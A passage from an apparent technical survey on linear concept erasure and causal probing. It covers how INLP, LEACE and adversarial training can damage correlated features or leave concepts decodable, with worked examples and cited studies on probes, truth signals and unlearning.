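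If a linear erasure does not change the output, this shows only that the network can produce that output without the concept in linear form at that layer. The evidence is strongest at the last layer, because only the output layer follows and its scores are linear. Even there, a linearly guarded concept can be recoverable from the predicted word, just as it can be from the predicted label of any classifier with enough labels.

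### Damage to correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise the opposite problem, that erasing a concept can change the output of a network that never used it. They argue that a probe trained on a concept may also rely on main-task features that correlate with the concept, so deleting the probe's direction can damage those features. They prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly.

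A small example shows why. Let each vector be (m, g), where m is a task feature, such as profession, and g is a gender feature. The training data consist of (1, 1) and (−1, 3) for one gender and (−1, −1) and (1, −3) for the other. The sign of g alone identifies the gender. But many probes are trained to maximize the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest point. Using g alone gives a margin of 1, while weighting m and g equally gives a margin of 1.41. Such a probe therefore also uses the profession feature, although this doesn't improve its accuracy.

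INLP now deletes the direction (1, 1), which turns the profession feature into (m − g)/2. For a new person with the vector (1, 3), the feature changes from 1 to −1. A profession classifier that used only m was unaffected by gender before the deletion, but now its prediction for this person flips because of gender. Further rounds can delete the rest of the vector.

To test this on language data, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same concept label, so that the classifiers wouldn't use the concept. They then applied INLP and kept the classifiers fixed. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

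Stopping INLP early can make the classifier depend on the concept being removed. On synthetic sentences, the classifier detected number words and initially ignored sentence length. When its accuracy began to fall, changing the length altered its predicted probability by about 25%.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will wrongly report that such classifiers use the concept. This is right if the loss of accuracy is the only evidence considered. Amnesic probing also requires a larger loss than random erasure causes, but this doesn't solve the problem, because erasing random directions is less likely to damage the correlated task features. Restoring the concept label is a better check, because the label can't fully replace a lost task feature unless the two are very strongly correlated.

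Adversarial training has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder that keeps the concept can have a wider margin on the main task than one that removes it, with the same adversary accuracy, so training may leave the concept in place. In their experiments, adversarial training also made a classifier start using a concept it had not used before.

Closed-form erasure solves part of the problem because it uses class means, so the few points nearest a decision boundary don't determine the direction. If the four vectors in the example are equally common, the mean of m is 0 for both genders, so LEACE changes only g and leaves the profession classifier unchanged. It also takes only one step, so it can't keep deleting directions.

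But LEACE doesn't help when the task feature correlates with the concept overall. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 45% of the data, and the other two vectors make up 5% each. The gender means are now ±(0.8, 1.2), and LEACE turns m into 0.6m − 0.4g, so the classifier that ignored gender now depends on it. The person with the vector (1, 3) again gets the opposite answer. Task-conditional erasure targets this kind of correlation, but it requires task labels.

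Reducing one of these two problems can also worsen the other. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful intervention may remove a concept more completely but also cause more collateral damage. A researcher who chooses a larger V to cover the later layers may therefore find it harder to explain a change in behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring an intervention by the harmonic mean of its completeness and selectivity. An eraser with a completeness of 0.95 and a selectivity of 0.20 scores only 0.33 overall.

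### Recent tests of decodability and behaviour

Many studies still delete only the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this isn't enough. If a vector contains the same value twice, as (y, y), deleting the first copy disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. The network's accuracy then depends on which copy it reads. In every case Jiang checked, new probes regained the original accuracy.

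He then used INLP to delete as many directions as necessary, up to a limit of 100, in small networks with vectors of 128 coordinates. Two of the tasks were parity, which asks whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far, and tracking a sequence of permutations of three objects. The last two columns give the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that it lost:

| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, INLP | Loss, random |
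|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% (16.7%) | 98% | 2% |

The first and third rows are good evidence that the networks depend on the deleted directions. In the second row, the network fails almost completely even though a new probe can still read the answer 86% of the time, so missing information can't be the only cause. The remaining layers, with their fixed weights, can't use the information that is left.

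In one Mamba network, a new probe scored 51.4% on parity after 23 deletions, but the network solved the task as well as before. The erasure took place after the network's last block. If a linear output layer follows, the network's decision is close to a linear rule on the edited vectors. In that case, the probe probably failed to find the rule, and the result doesn't imply a non-linear computation.

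Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models on parity. Erasure removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, while random deletions of equal size removed less than 3%. However, new probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across his two tasks, so most of these erasures were incomplete.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They prompted the model to answer factual questions falsely and used a linear probe to read a signal for truth from its activations. They then split these activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. Only 12 features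 were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Deleting features that ranked highly in both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. Yet deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones. The shared features would be expected to affect the answers more, since Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for that influence. The small effect of the probe-only features is more informative, because they were closely aligned with the probe. With different samples of the data, deleting shared features changed an average of 10.5% of answers and deleting probe-only features changed 5.9%, a smaller gap.

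Two other papers report similar mismatches. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe that detects false premises in the language model Minerva-7B with 77% accuracy. Ablating what the probe found changed the output in only three cases, no more than an unrelated control did. By Jiang's argument, this shows that the model ignores the information only if a new probe also fails after the ablation.

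In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a small language model did worse than chance on a forced-choice task. A linear probe found a direction that seemed a plausible cause of the low accuracy, but removing it lowered accuracy further, from 31.7% to 29.0%, while removing control directions had little effect. The direction influenced the answer, but in the opposite way from what the hypothesis predicted.

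Behaviour can also change while a concept remains decodable. Unlearning methods train a language model to stop producing certain knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tests several of these methods by training a decoder to write out the supposedly forgotten answers from each layer's vectors. It finds that the methods mostly stop the model from expressing the knowledge but leave it in the hidden layers. A decoder this flexible might supply some of the answers itself, a problem that control tasks address. But if the knowledge is still there, the model isn't guarded against someone who can read its activations, even if it no longer gives the answers.
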